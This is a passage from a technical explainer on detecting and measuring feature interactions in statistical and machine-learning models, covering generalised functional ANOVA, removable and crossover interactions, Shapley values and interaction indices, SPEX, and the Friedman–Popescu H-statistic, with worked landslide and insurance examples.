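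Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should come from the true distribution of the features, which has to be estimated. They compare equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. Equal weights count feature combinations that rarely or never occur as much as common ones. Observed frequencies can be very noisy in cells with few observations.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the simple formula for the terms can produce an interaction that the function doesn't have. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal with correlation 0.8, and let F = x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. The average of F at a given x₁ is 1.8x₁, because x₂ tends to be high when x₁ is high. The formula therefore gives main effects of 1.8x₁ and 1.8x₂, which leaves an "interaction" of −0.8(x₁ + x₂). Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models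 with dependent inputs*, prove that the features must be independent for the formula to match their unique decomposition for every function.

In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a widely used remedy, the generalised functional ANOVA, building on work by Charles Stone and Jianhua Huang. It still requires a pair term to average to zero along each of its features, but calculates the averages from the joint distribution. The pair term is then uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, though the main effects may be correlated with each other. Purification weighted by observed frequencies computes this version, and it correctly finds no interaction in x₁ + x₂.

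The remedy has a surprising effect on products. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features, x₁x₂ is all interaction. If their correlation is 0.8, the generalised decomposition is

x₁x₂ = −0.18 + 0.49x₁² + 0.49x₂² + pure interaction

up to the centring of the two squared terms. For a correlation ρ, the pure interaction's share of the variance is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))², which is only 5% here. The two U-shaped main effects take the rest. In the earlier regression example, a product stood in for the square of one feature. Here the squares stand in for a product, because the decomposition gives main effects everything they can express.

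Il Idrissi and colleagues describe another definition, which measures the pure interaction on an independent copy of the features, where each feature keeps its own distribution but the correlation between them is removed. Under this definition, x₁x₂ is 100% interaction whatever the original correlation. The 5% figure better measures how much an additive model would miss on the existing population, while the 100% figure better describes the function itself. But the independent copy includes combinations that may never occur, such as very steep ground that stays saturated, and a fitted model's predictions there are extrapolations.

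When features are correlated, their main effects can overlap, so the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore report each term's own variance and its covariance with the other terms.

The generalised decomposition is unique only under certain conditions. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) assumes that every combination of values is at least some fixed fraction as common as it would be under independence, which rules out data in which some combinations never occur. Il Idrissi and colleagues make a weaker assumption, roughly that no group of features determines another and that the dependence between groups does not come too close to that. But a weaker assumption does not make up for missing data. If one of the four cells in a two-by-two table is empty, an additive model fits the other three exactly,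 so the pure interaction is zero on the observed data, whatever the model being decomposed would predict in the fourth cell.

For continuous features, the generalised decomposition was long defined only as the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. Ferrere and colleagues construct explicit building blocks for it by dividing products of polynomials by the density of the features involved. An analyst can then estimate the terms by least squares from a black box's predictions. The theory requires each feature to have a bounded range and the joint density to stay above some positive constant.

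Ferrere and colleagues tried a simple version on neural networks, boosted trees and additive models fitted to six datasets. In about half of the cases, main effects alone reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the model's predictions. In the rest, main effects and pair terms together did so. Ferrere and colleagues have not yet worked out how errors in the estimated densities affect the terms.

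### Interactions that depend on the scale

Even with the weights settled, an interaction can disappear when the scale changes. Logarithms remove the one in the slope-stability table because the log of a product is a sum of logs. The same argument covers any function g of a product of positive features:

g(x₁x₂) = h(log x₁ + log x₂), where h(u) = g(eᵘ)

If g is strictly increasing, so is h, and using the inverse of h as the link function gives log x₁ + log x₂. An additive model with that link can represent the multiplicative mechanism without a product term.

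Suppose the odds of a landslide are proportional to some power m of the failure index. The log-odds are then a constant plus m·log S plus m·log k(W), where S is the gradient and k(W) is the wetness factor. An additive logistic model with flexible curves fits this perfectly. If the log-odds instead rise linearly with the failure index, the model needs an interaction. The gradient and the wetness factor multiply in both cases, so the presence or absence of a fitted interaction on the log-odds scale is weak evidence about the mechanism.

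An ordinary regression with a product term has the same property over part of its range. If d is positive, the shift identity allows the model to be written as

a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁x₂ = (a − bc/d) + d(x₁ + c/d)(x₂ + b/d)

If a model is a constant plus a product of two factors, subtracting the constant and taking logs makes it additive wherever both factors are positive. The invented landslide model from the regression example can be written as −4.9 + 2(P + 0.5)(S − 0.1), so its interaction is removable on all gradients above 0.1.

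Changing the scale can also create an interaction, as when an analyst takes effects that are additive in log-odds and converts them to probabilities. Psychologists have a particular reason to worry about scale because they use measurements such as recall rates to study processes they can't observe. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that an interaction in response probabilities supports a conclusion about memory only if the researcher specifies how the probabilities relate to memory.

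*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses a 100 km drive to illustrate how an interaction can depend on the choice of scale. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so there is an interaction in travel time but not in speed.

### Crossover interactions

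An interaction is removable if some monotone transformation of the outcome, one that preserves or completely reverses the order of its values, makes the effects additive. In a crossover interaction, such as XOR, a feature's effect changes direction as another feature varies. If saturation raised the failure index on steep slopes and lowered it on gentle ones, no monotone transformation could make the two effects equal, because they would still have opposite directions.

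A quick check for a two-by-two table is to compare the size of each feature's average effect with the size of the interaction, measured as half the difference of differences. If the interaction is smaller than both average effects, neither feature's effect changes direction, and a monotone transformation can remove the interaction. In the slope-stability table, the average effects are 0.50 and 0.75 and the interaction is 0.25, so it is removable. The subtitle of *Buy three but get only two* states the general rule that the smallest of the three effects is "always uninterpretable".

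AND lies on the boundary between removable and nonremovable interactions. One feature has no effect when the other is 0, and no transformation that keeps distinct values distinct can turn that zero effect into a positive one. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline because, in real data, they depend on showing that an effect is exactly zero, which a nonsignificant test can't do. The slope formula has the same problem on perfectly flat ground, where wetness has no effect, so its interaction is removable only if every site has some gradient.

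Checking for a crossover requires looking at both features' effects, because lines that don't cross with one feature on the horizontal axis can cross with the other feature there. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, often by eye because the articles omitted the necessary tests. Only 4 were clear crossovers. In a separate questionnaire, only 4 of 100 students and researchers recognised that a change of scale could remove an interaction.

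In larger tables and continuous surfaces, an interaction without a crossover may still be impossible to remove. For positive features, x₁ + x₂ + x₁²x₂ always rises with both x₁ and x₂, so it has no crossover. A smooth monotone transformation can make such a surface additive only if the ratio of the surface's slopes in x₁ and x₂ is a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. Here the ratio is (1 + 2x₁x₂)/(1 + x₁²), which doesn't factor that way, so no such transformation works.

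A crossover in a fitted model can also be trivial. In the invented landslide model, the effect of rain changes sign at a gradient of 0.1, where the ground is so gentle that few landslides occur. Berrington de González and Cox advise against interpreting a crossing point unless it lies in a reasonably central part of the data.

When a study tests many interactions, their signs can help show whether the scale produced them. *The geometry of G × E* (Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) assumes that genes and environments act additively on some scale, with constant variance, and that the analyst's scale bends in only one direction relative to it, as a logarithm or an exponential does. If the environment's effect is the same throughout, every gene that raises the outcome then has an interaction of the same sign, and every gene that lowers it has one of the opposite sign. If the signs are mixed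 within either group, this kind of change of scale cannot explain all of the interactions at once.

In data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, all the interactions that Sadowski and colleagues detected between genes and age for LDL cholesterol fitted the consistent pattern. They disappeared when the researchers added statin use to the model. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, and older people are more likely to take them, so treatment had produced the pattern. Consistent signs are only a warning, though, because in simulations with real interactions of random sign, taking logs or squares still made more than 75% of the detected interactions consistent.

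Changing the scale to remove an interaction is not always an improvement. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of a cube-root transformation, which may make effects additive but is hard to interpret unless the outcome is something like a volume. A planner estimating how many more landslides a wet year will bring to steep ground needs the probability scale, even if the effects are additive in log-odds.

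## How additive explanations hide a product, and what Shapley interaction indices recover

Analysts usually explain a fitted black-box model by drawing one curve per feature or by giving each feature a score. These explanations are additive even when the model is not, so the effect of a product of two features either disappears or is included in those features' scores, where it looks like two separate effects.

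### Flat curves for a product

Let f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. With x₁ set to a in every case, its partial dependence is:

mean of a·x₂ = a × (mean of x₂) = 0

The result is zero for every a, so the curve is flat. The curve of x₂ is flat for the same reason. Someone who saw only these two curves would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine the output exactly. Correlation between the features would not change the curves, because partial dependence pairs each value of x₁ with every value of x₂ in the data.

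If x₂ instead has mean μ₂, the curve of x₁ is a straight line with slope μ₂. In a model that multiplies precipitation by terrain steepness, the precipitation curve therefore shows the effect of rain at the average steepness, but not that the effect is larger on steeper ground.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves do reveal the product. They are the separate lines that partial dependence averages together. The analyst plots one line per case by varying x₁ and keeping that case's other features fixed. For f = x₁x₂, a case with x₂ = 2 gives a line that rises by 2 per unit of x₁, and a case with x₂ = −2 gives a line that falls by 2. The two lines cross at the origin and average to zero.

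ICE lines for x₁ that aren't parallel show that x₁ interacts with another feature, and colouring the lines by the value of a candidate feature can help identify which one. The plot should use the link scale, because converting log-odds to probabilities makes lines non-parallel even without an interaction.

### The Shapley value of a product

Shapley values explain a single prediction, unlike partial dependence, which describes a model's average behaviour. Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as players and the prediction as the proceeds.

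The calculation needs a value function v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. A common choice is to set the known features to the case's own values and average over the data for the rest, exactly as partial dependence does. For the product of two independent features with means μ₁ and μ₂, the four values are:

v(neither) = μ₁μ₂

v(x₁ only) = x₁μ₂

v(x₂ only) = μ₁x₂

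v(both) = x₁x₂

The features can be revealed in two orders. If x₁ comes first, it changes the prediction from μ₁μ₂ to x₁μ₂, a contribution of (x₁ − μ₁)μ₂. If it comes second, it changes the prediction from μ₁x₂ to x₁x₂, a contribution of (x₁ − μ₁)x₂. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ₁ = ½(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ + μ₂)

Suppose both means are 1, so that the average prediction is 1, and consider three cases that all have x₁ = 3:

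| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Effect of one more unit of x₁ | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley value of x₁ changes from case to case although x₁ does not. Rewriting the formula shows why:

φ₁ = (x₁ − μ₁)μ₂ + ½(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)

The first part is the main effect of x₁, which is 2 in all three cases. The second part is half of the pure interaction, as defined in the functional ANOVA. When both features are 3, the pure interaction is 4, so each feature receives 2. Half of x₁'s score of 4 therefore comes from the interaction, but readers can't tell this from a report that lists "x₁: 4, x₂: 4", because an additive model could produce the same scores.

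When x₂ is −1, x₁'s main effect (2) and its share of the interaction (−2) cancel, so its score is zero, even though increasing x₁ by another unit would lower the prediction.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that the same rule holds for any model. A feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in: half of each two-feature term, a third of each three-feature term, and so on. They also stress that Shapley values don't describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. The bottom row of the table differs from the Shapley values of x₁ in every column.

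The division also depends on the baseline. If an analyst compares the case (3, 3) with a reference case of (0, 0) instead of the data averages, neither feature changes the prediction on its own. The whole 9 then comes from the interaction, and each feature scores 4.5.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) constructs two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features of mean zero. At the point (1, 1, 1), both models predict 3, and every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But raising x₂ by one unit adds 1 to the first prediction and 2 to the second.

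Their other example is an invented admissions rule with the score g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is −1 or 1 for two departments. The rule admits anyone with a positive score. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. The Shapley value of gender for the rejected applicant is zero, because gender's main effect of +1 cancels its half of the −2 interaction.

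### A local linear explanation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples points around the case, gives nearby points more weight, and fits a linear model to the black box's predictions at those points. Around a case (a₁, a₂), the product splits as it does around the means, into a constant, the linear terms a₂(x₁ − a₁) and a₁(x₂ − a₂), and the product (x₁ − a₁)(x₂ − a₂). If the samples vary independently around the case, the linear fit keeps everything except that last product. The coefficient of x₁ is then a₂, which is 3 at (3, 3) and 1 at (3, 1). These are the correct effects of one more unit of x₁, as in the bottom row of the table. But a single explanation doesn't show that the coefficient of x₁ comes from the value of x₂. It also understates joint changes. Raising both features from 3 to 4 adds 7 to the prediction, but the two coefficients add up to only 6.

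In practice, LIME's coefficients depend on where the software draws its samples and how quickly the weights fall with distance. For example, a very wide neighbourhood centred on the data averages would move the coefficient of x₁ towards μ₂.

### How often additive explanations mislead

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest on data from the *Titanic* and examined its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, whose chance of survival it put at 96%. They compared LIME and SHAP with Break Down, a method that reveals the features in one chosen order. (Shapley values are the average of Break Down's results over all orders.)

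| | LIME | SHAP | Break Down: sex, class, age | Break Down: sex, age, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |

The two Break Down columns are better evidence of an interaction than the disagreement between LIME and SHAP, because the columns differ only in the order of the features. LIME and SHAP can disagree without an interaction, since LIME's scores are coefficients of a local model and don't add up to the prediction. Once sex is known, the boy's age alone adds 27 percentage points and his class alone subtracts 7, but together they add 75, so about 55 points come from the combination of age and class.

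To see how common this is, Gosiewska and Biecek built iBreakDown, which can show a pair of features as a single item when their joint effect differs enough from the sum of their separate effects. They fitted four models to each of 28 datasets and explained 50 predictions per model, for a total of 5,600. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 36%, with 51% for random forests and 33% to 46% for boosted trees two or three levels deep.

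The tables also show interactions in 15% of explanations for boosted trees with one split each, which are additive models. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlated features, but their algorithm sets feature values directly, which gives an interaction of exactly zero for any additive function, even when features are correlated. A likelier cause is the scale of the predictions. Boosted classifiers usually add their terms in log-odds, so if the explanations were of probabilities, the conversion would have created interactions. It may also have created some of the interactions found in the deeper models.

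Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms in one or more features, and compared the true size of each term with the sizes given by five explanation methods. Errors grew for all five methods with the number of features, the number of interactions and the order of the interactions. SHAP did best. On models fitted to four real datasets, its average cosine distance from the truth (0 means the same proportions) was at most 0.05, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

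This test allows an explanation to split a product into separate scores. If a formula contains x₁x₂ and the explanation scores x₁ and x₂ separately, the test adds the two scores before comparing them with the true term. SHAP's scores of 4 and 4 for the case (3, 3) would therefore count as fully correct. The study measures whether a method assigns the right total to a group of interacting features, which SHAP usually does, but not whether a reader could tell that the features interact.

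Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual as a warning for readers of Shapley values. It measures how much a feature's contribution varies with the set of features already revealed. With the partial dependence value function, the residual is zero if the feature has no interactions in the model.

Kumar and colleagues calculated residuals for a decision tree that predicts from light level and hour whether an office is occupied. For one case, the average prediction was 0.24. Knowing only that the light reading was 320 raised it to 0.40, and knowing only that the hour was 10 raised it to 0.25, but knowing both lowered it to 0.01. Light therefore contributes +0.16 if it is added first and −0.24 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.04, which makes an influential feature look unimportant, but its residual is large. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether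 residuals help people make better decisions, which they list as future work.

### When an additive summary is enough

A single-feature summary can be a correct answer to a narrower question. The flat partial dependence curve correctly shows that setting x₁ to the same new value in every case would leave the average prediction unchanged, which may be what someone choosing one policy for a whole population needs to know. Any report restricted to single features has to assign the joint effect to individual features, and Shapley values of 4 and 4 are a fair way to divide a difference of 8 between two features that play identical roles.

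Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, if a model has no interactions, Shapley values computed with the partial dependence value function recover each feature's curve exactly, apart from a constant, even when the features are strongly correlated.

Shapley values from many cases can also reveal an interaction that isn't visible in a single case. In a plot of the Shapley value of x₁ against x₁, the points for an additive model all lie on one curve. The points for the product spread vertically, so the Shapley values at x₁ = 3 include 0, 2 and 4.

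This check fails with another common value function, which averages only over cases that share the known feature values. Kumar and colleagues use the additive model x₁ + 3x₂, with features of mean zero, variance 1 and correlation α. At the point (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α. When α is 0.8, they are 1.8 and 2.2, so the features look almost equally important although one coefficient is three times the other. Correlation between features can therefore cause scatter in such a plot even when the model has no interaction.

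### Giving pairs their own scores

In some applications the joint effect is the main interest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, gives drug combinations, interactions between proteins, and language as examples. Interaction indices deal with these by scoring groups of features as well as single ones. For pairs, they all start from the difference of differences, calculated with some set T of other features already known:

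Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T and i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

The two-feature product has no other features, so Δ₁₂ has a single value, (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), which is the pure interaction. In larger models, Δ can change with T, and the indices differ in how they average it over T and in what they assign to the single features.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, treats the pair as a single player. It averages Δ over the sets of features that come before that player in a random order. With p features, the index is:

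Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

The sum runs over all sets T that exclude i and j. The index for a single feature is its ordinary Shapley value.

SHAP interaction values arrange these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each feature. They split each pair's index equally between the pair's two cells. The diagonal cell for each feature holds its Shapley value minus the other cells in its row.

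For the Shapley-Taylor index (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*), the analyst first chooses the largest group size to report. If that is two, a single feature's score is the change it makes when no other feature is known. A pair's score is the average of Δ over random orders of all the features, where T is the set of features that come before both members of the pair.

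*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) assigns scores to features and pairs so that, for every set S, the scores of the features and pairs inside S add up to something close to the value function v(S). It fits the scores by weighted least squares and requires an exact match for the empty and full sets. The weights are the same ones that give the ordinary Shapley value when only single features are allowed.

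### Two products compared

For the two-feature product at (3, 3), the methods agree that the pair's score is 4. A three-feature product separates them. Let f = x₁x₂x₃, with independent features of mean zero, and explain the case (1, 1, 1). The value function is 1 when all three features are known and 0 otherwise. When no score may cover more than two features, the results are:

| | Two-way product: each feature | Two-way: the pair | Three-way product: each feature | Three-way: each pair |
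|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SHAP interaction values (both cells) | 2 | 4 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 4 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

The scores should add up to 8 for the two-way product and 1 for the three-way product. The Shapley interaction index scores add up to 12 and 2.5 because the index counts the interaction once in the Shapley values and again in the pair scores. The other three methods give the correct totals. SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap give the same scores for these two products but differ when there are four or more features. In a four-way product, a pair scores 1/3 with SHAP interaction values and 3/10 with Faith-Shap.

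All of the indices satisfy three axioms: linearity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores) and dummy (a feature with no influence has no interactions). Adding efficiency, which requires the correct total, is enough to single out the Shapley value when only single features get scores. Tsai and colleagues explain that it is not enough once pairs get scores too, so each index needs a further condition:

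- The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency and uses the recursive axiom. A pair's score must equal the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is absent.
- Shapley-Taylor keeps efficiency and adds the interaction distribution axiom. A pure three-way product must give nothing to single features, and the largest groups allowed must absorb all of it.
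- Faith-Shap keeps efficiency and requires the scores to be the best approximation of the value function.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their index, Shapley-Taylor, with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, as one might expect. SHAP interaction values give each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3), so the main effects turn negative when c is above 6. Faith-Shap has the same problem because it gives the same values in this example.

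Faith-Shap's negative scores give a better approximation, though. The three-way product is 0 when only one or two features are known. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 with one known feature and 1/6 with two, while Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 and 1/3. Summed over the three single features and three pairs, the squared error is 1/6 for Faith-Shap, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 5/3 for ordinary Shapley values.

Tsai and colleagues find a worse failure of Shapley-Taylor in a game with 11 workers. The task needs at least two people. Each worker adds 1 unit of output, and every pair loses 0.2 units to friction, so all 11 together produce 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every worker and every pair, because one worker alone produces nothing and all 11 together also produce nothing. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the game.

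Faith-Shap can give unintuitive results. In a majority vote among three features, the output is 1 when at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find odd. Faith-Shap's formula also gives every pair zero, and it gives each feature 1/3. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each individual feature zero.

These indices disagree only when the model contains interactions among more features than the scored groups include. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP interaction values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover a model exactly if it has no interactions among three or more features. For boosted trees with at most two splits along any path, or for a GA2M, the choice of index therefore makes no difference on the scale where the model adds its terms.

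Pair scores still need careful interpretation in applications. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that, in a random forest for Boston house prices, the interaction had the opposite sign to the main effects in most of the influential pairs. They suspect that the features are correlated, so the second adds little once the first is known. *From Black-Box Predictions to Trustworthy Landslide Susceptibility Mapping Using Explainable AI* (Abdelkader, Abriha and Csámer, 2026) reports that SHAP interaction analysis identified two landslide mechanisms in East Cairo, human disturbance within 200 metres of road cuts and structural instability on slopes facing between 225° and 320°. Both fit the local geology, but each is described by a range of one feature, which by itself is not evidence of an interaction.

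### The cost of counting subsets

Calculating exact Shapley values and interaction indices requires v(S) for every set of features, and p features have 2ᵖ sets. The Himalayan landslide study has 15 features, which gives 32,768 sets. If each v(S) is an average over 50 background cases, explaining one prediction takes about 1.6 million model evaluations. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit for their exact calculation at 20 to 30 features.

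Random sampling makes the Shapley interaction index faster to estimate, but it is still too slow for large problems. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) used 200 samples to estimate the index for a neural network with 500 features. They calculated that scoring all pairs of features for 1,000 cases would take about 1,000 hours, and proposed a method based on the network's derivatives instead.

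Decision trees allow a much faster exact calculation. The path to a leaf at depth 6 involves at most six features, so the leaf's contribution takes at most 2⁶ = 64 values, however many features the dataset has. By linearity, an algorithm can handle each leaf separately and add the results. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, tracks how many subsets of each size reach a leaf without listing them, so its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of exponentially. To get SHAP interaction values for a pair of features, it calculates each feature's Shapley value twice, once with the other feature present and once with it absent, as the recursive axiom suggests.

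SHAP-IQ (2023) works with any model and can estimate several of the indices. It samples sets of features and uses each model evaluation to update the estimates for all interactions. It keeps a separate estimate for every possible interaction up to the chosen size, which means about 79 million estimates for 100 features and groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts SHAP-IQ's limit at about 20 features.

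### Searching for a few large interactions

The problem is harder in language models, because every word in a prompt can be a feature. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although both words are negative and only their combination is positive.

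SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are large, so it doesn't have to list every candidate interaction. It masks different sets of words and records how the output changes. It then writes the output as a sum of coefficients, one per group of words, and flips a coefficient's sign once for each masked word in its group. This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs, and simple formulas convert its coefficients into any of the interaction indices.

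SPEX chooses masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, and it measures only the total in each bin. Since few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift flips the signs of some coefficients, and the sequence of flips for a coefficient identifies its group of words. The shifts follow an error-correcting code of the kind used in communications, so SPEX can still find the right group when noise corrupts some of the signs.

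For 100 features and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 model evaluations. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured faithfulness, the share of variance in the model's output that an explanation predicts when random parts of the input are masked. SPEX improved on single-feature methods by up to about 20% on long inputs. For one question with 128 sentences of context, its top three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

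Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to help diagnose an error by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

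ProxySPEX cuts the number of evaluations by about a factor of ten. Butler and colleagues noticed that large interactions tend to come with large effects for their subsets, the same pattern that heredity rules assume in regression. In the two tasks they checked, when one feature was removed from a leading interaction, the remaining group was also among the leading ones more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on a sample of masked inputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

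Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation itself. With random masks, an AND of two words has main effects as large as its interaction. A tree that chooses one split at a time could easily miss an XOR, which has no main effects.

Across four datasets with roughly 60 to 500 features, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. Butler and colleagues compared it with the lasso because SHAP had done much worse in the earlier SPEX tests, with explained variance below zero. SHAP did badly partly because Shapley values give most weight to sets in which nearly all or almost none of the features are known, while the random masks used in the tests usually remove about half.

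Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse, and that even its reduced number of evaluations may be too many for slow or expensive models. They add that people may find long lists of interactions hard to interpret.

The same estimator also works on tabular data. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied SPEX to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, and used the interactions it found as terms in additive models for 79 datasets. They compared nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which used SPEX with different indices. On regression tasks, the average ranks of these seven (lower is better) ranged from 3.52 for Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all sets equally, to 4.61 for the raw Fourier coefficients. Shapley-Taylor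 (3.64) and Faith-Shap (3.65) were almost tied, and both did better than the Shapley interaction index (4.08). These datasets had fewer than ten features, so an exact calculation could have covered every set, at most 512 per dataset.

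## Measuring interactions from a model's predictions

Shapley interaction indices explain one prediction at a time. To give a pair of features a single score for the whole model, analysts can compute the pair's partial dependence surface, subtract the main effects and measure what remains. This needs only predictions, so it works for any model. Looking inside the model for rules that combine two features is less reliable because such a rule may reflect only the main effects of correlated features, as Fokkema (2017) notes in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*.

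### From a grid of predictions to a residual table

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a few values of each feature, such as evenly spaced quantiles or the full list of categories.
2. For each combination of values, set the two features to those values in every case, leave the other features alone and run the model on its link scale.
3. Average the predictions over the cases. Each average fills one cell of a table.
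4. From each cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean.

Suppose an invented landslide model gives these average log-odds for three gradients and two amounts of rain:

| | Dry year | Wet year | Row mean | Residual, dry | Residual, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | −5.1 | −4.9 | −5.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Moderate | −4.1 | −3.9 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
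| Steep | −3.4 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Column mean | −4.2 | −3.8 | −4.0 | 0 | 0 |

For steep ground in a wet year, the residual is −2.6 + 3.0 + 3.8 − 4.0 = 0.2. The log-odds there are 0.2 higher than the separate effects of steepness and rain predict, which makes the odds about 22% higher. If the surface were additive, every residual would be zero.

The residual for gentle ground in a wet year is −0.1 because rain raises the log-odds there by 0.2, which is less than its average effect of 0.4. The negative value does not mean that rain makes gentle ground safer. Step 4 (purification with equal weights) makes every row and column of residuals sum to zero, so an unusual effect in one row also changes the residuals in the others.

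The interaction variance is the mean square of the residuals, which here is (4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04)/6 = 0.02. Its square root, 0.14, is the typical size of a residual in log-odds. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, call this variance "interaction energy" and use it to rank feature pairs.

Residual tables can also show where an interaction occurs. In French motor insurance data, Gao and Sun found that the strongest pair was vehicle age and brand, and that 64% of its interaction variance came from one cell, new cars of brand B12. The residual there was +0.85 on the log scale, so the predicted claim rate was 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand would give. New B12 cars also had a high claim rate in the raw data, at 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and at most 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

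### The H-statistic and its variants

The best-known score of this kind is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008. For a pair of features it is:

Hⱼₖ² = Σᵢ [F̂ⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − F̂ⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − F̂ₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ F̂ⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

Here F̂ⱼₖ is the partial dependence surface of the pair, F̂ⱼ and F̂ₖ are the two single-feature curves, and all three are shifted to average zero. The numerator sums the squared residuals and the denominator sums the squared values of the surface, main effects included, so the ratio is the share of the surface's variation that is not additive. Friedman and Popescu evaluate both sums at the feature values of the observed cases, but one can use a grid instead. In the landslide table, the variance is 0.667 for steepness, 0.04 for rain and 0.02 for the interaction, so H² is 0.02/0.727, or about 0.03.

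A second version measures whether a feature interacts with anything at all:

Hⱼ² = Σᵢ [F(xᵢ) − F̂ⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − F̂₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)]² / Σᵢ F(xᵢ)²

F̂₋ⱼ is the partial dependence on all the features except xⱼ. If xⱼ has no interactions, the model's prediction is the sum of F̂₋ⱼ and the partial dependence on xⱼ, so Hⱼ² is zero. The denominator is now the variation of the whole model's predictions.

The three-way version isolates what three features do jointly beyond their pairs. Its numerator squares

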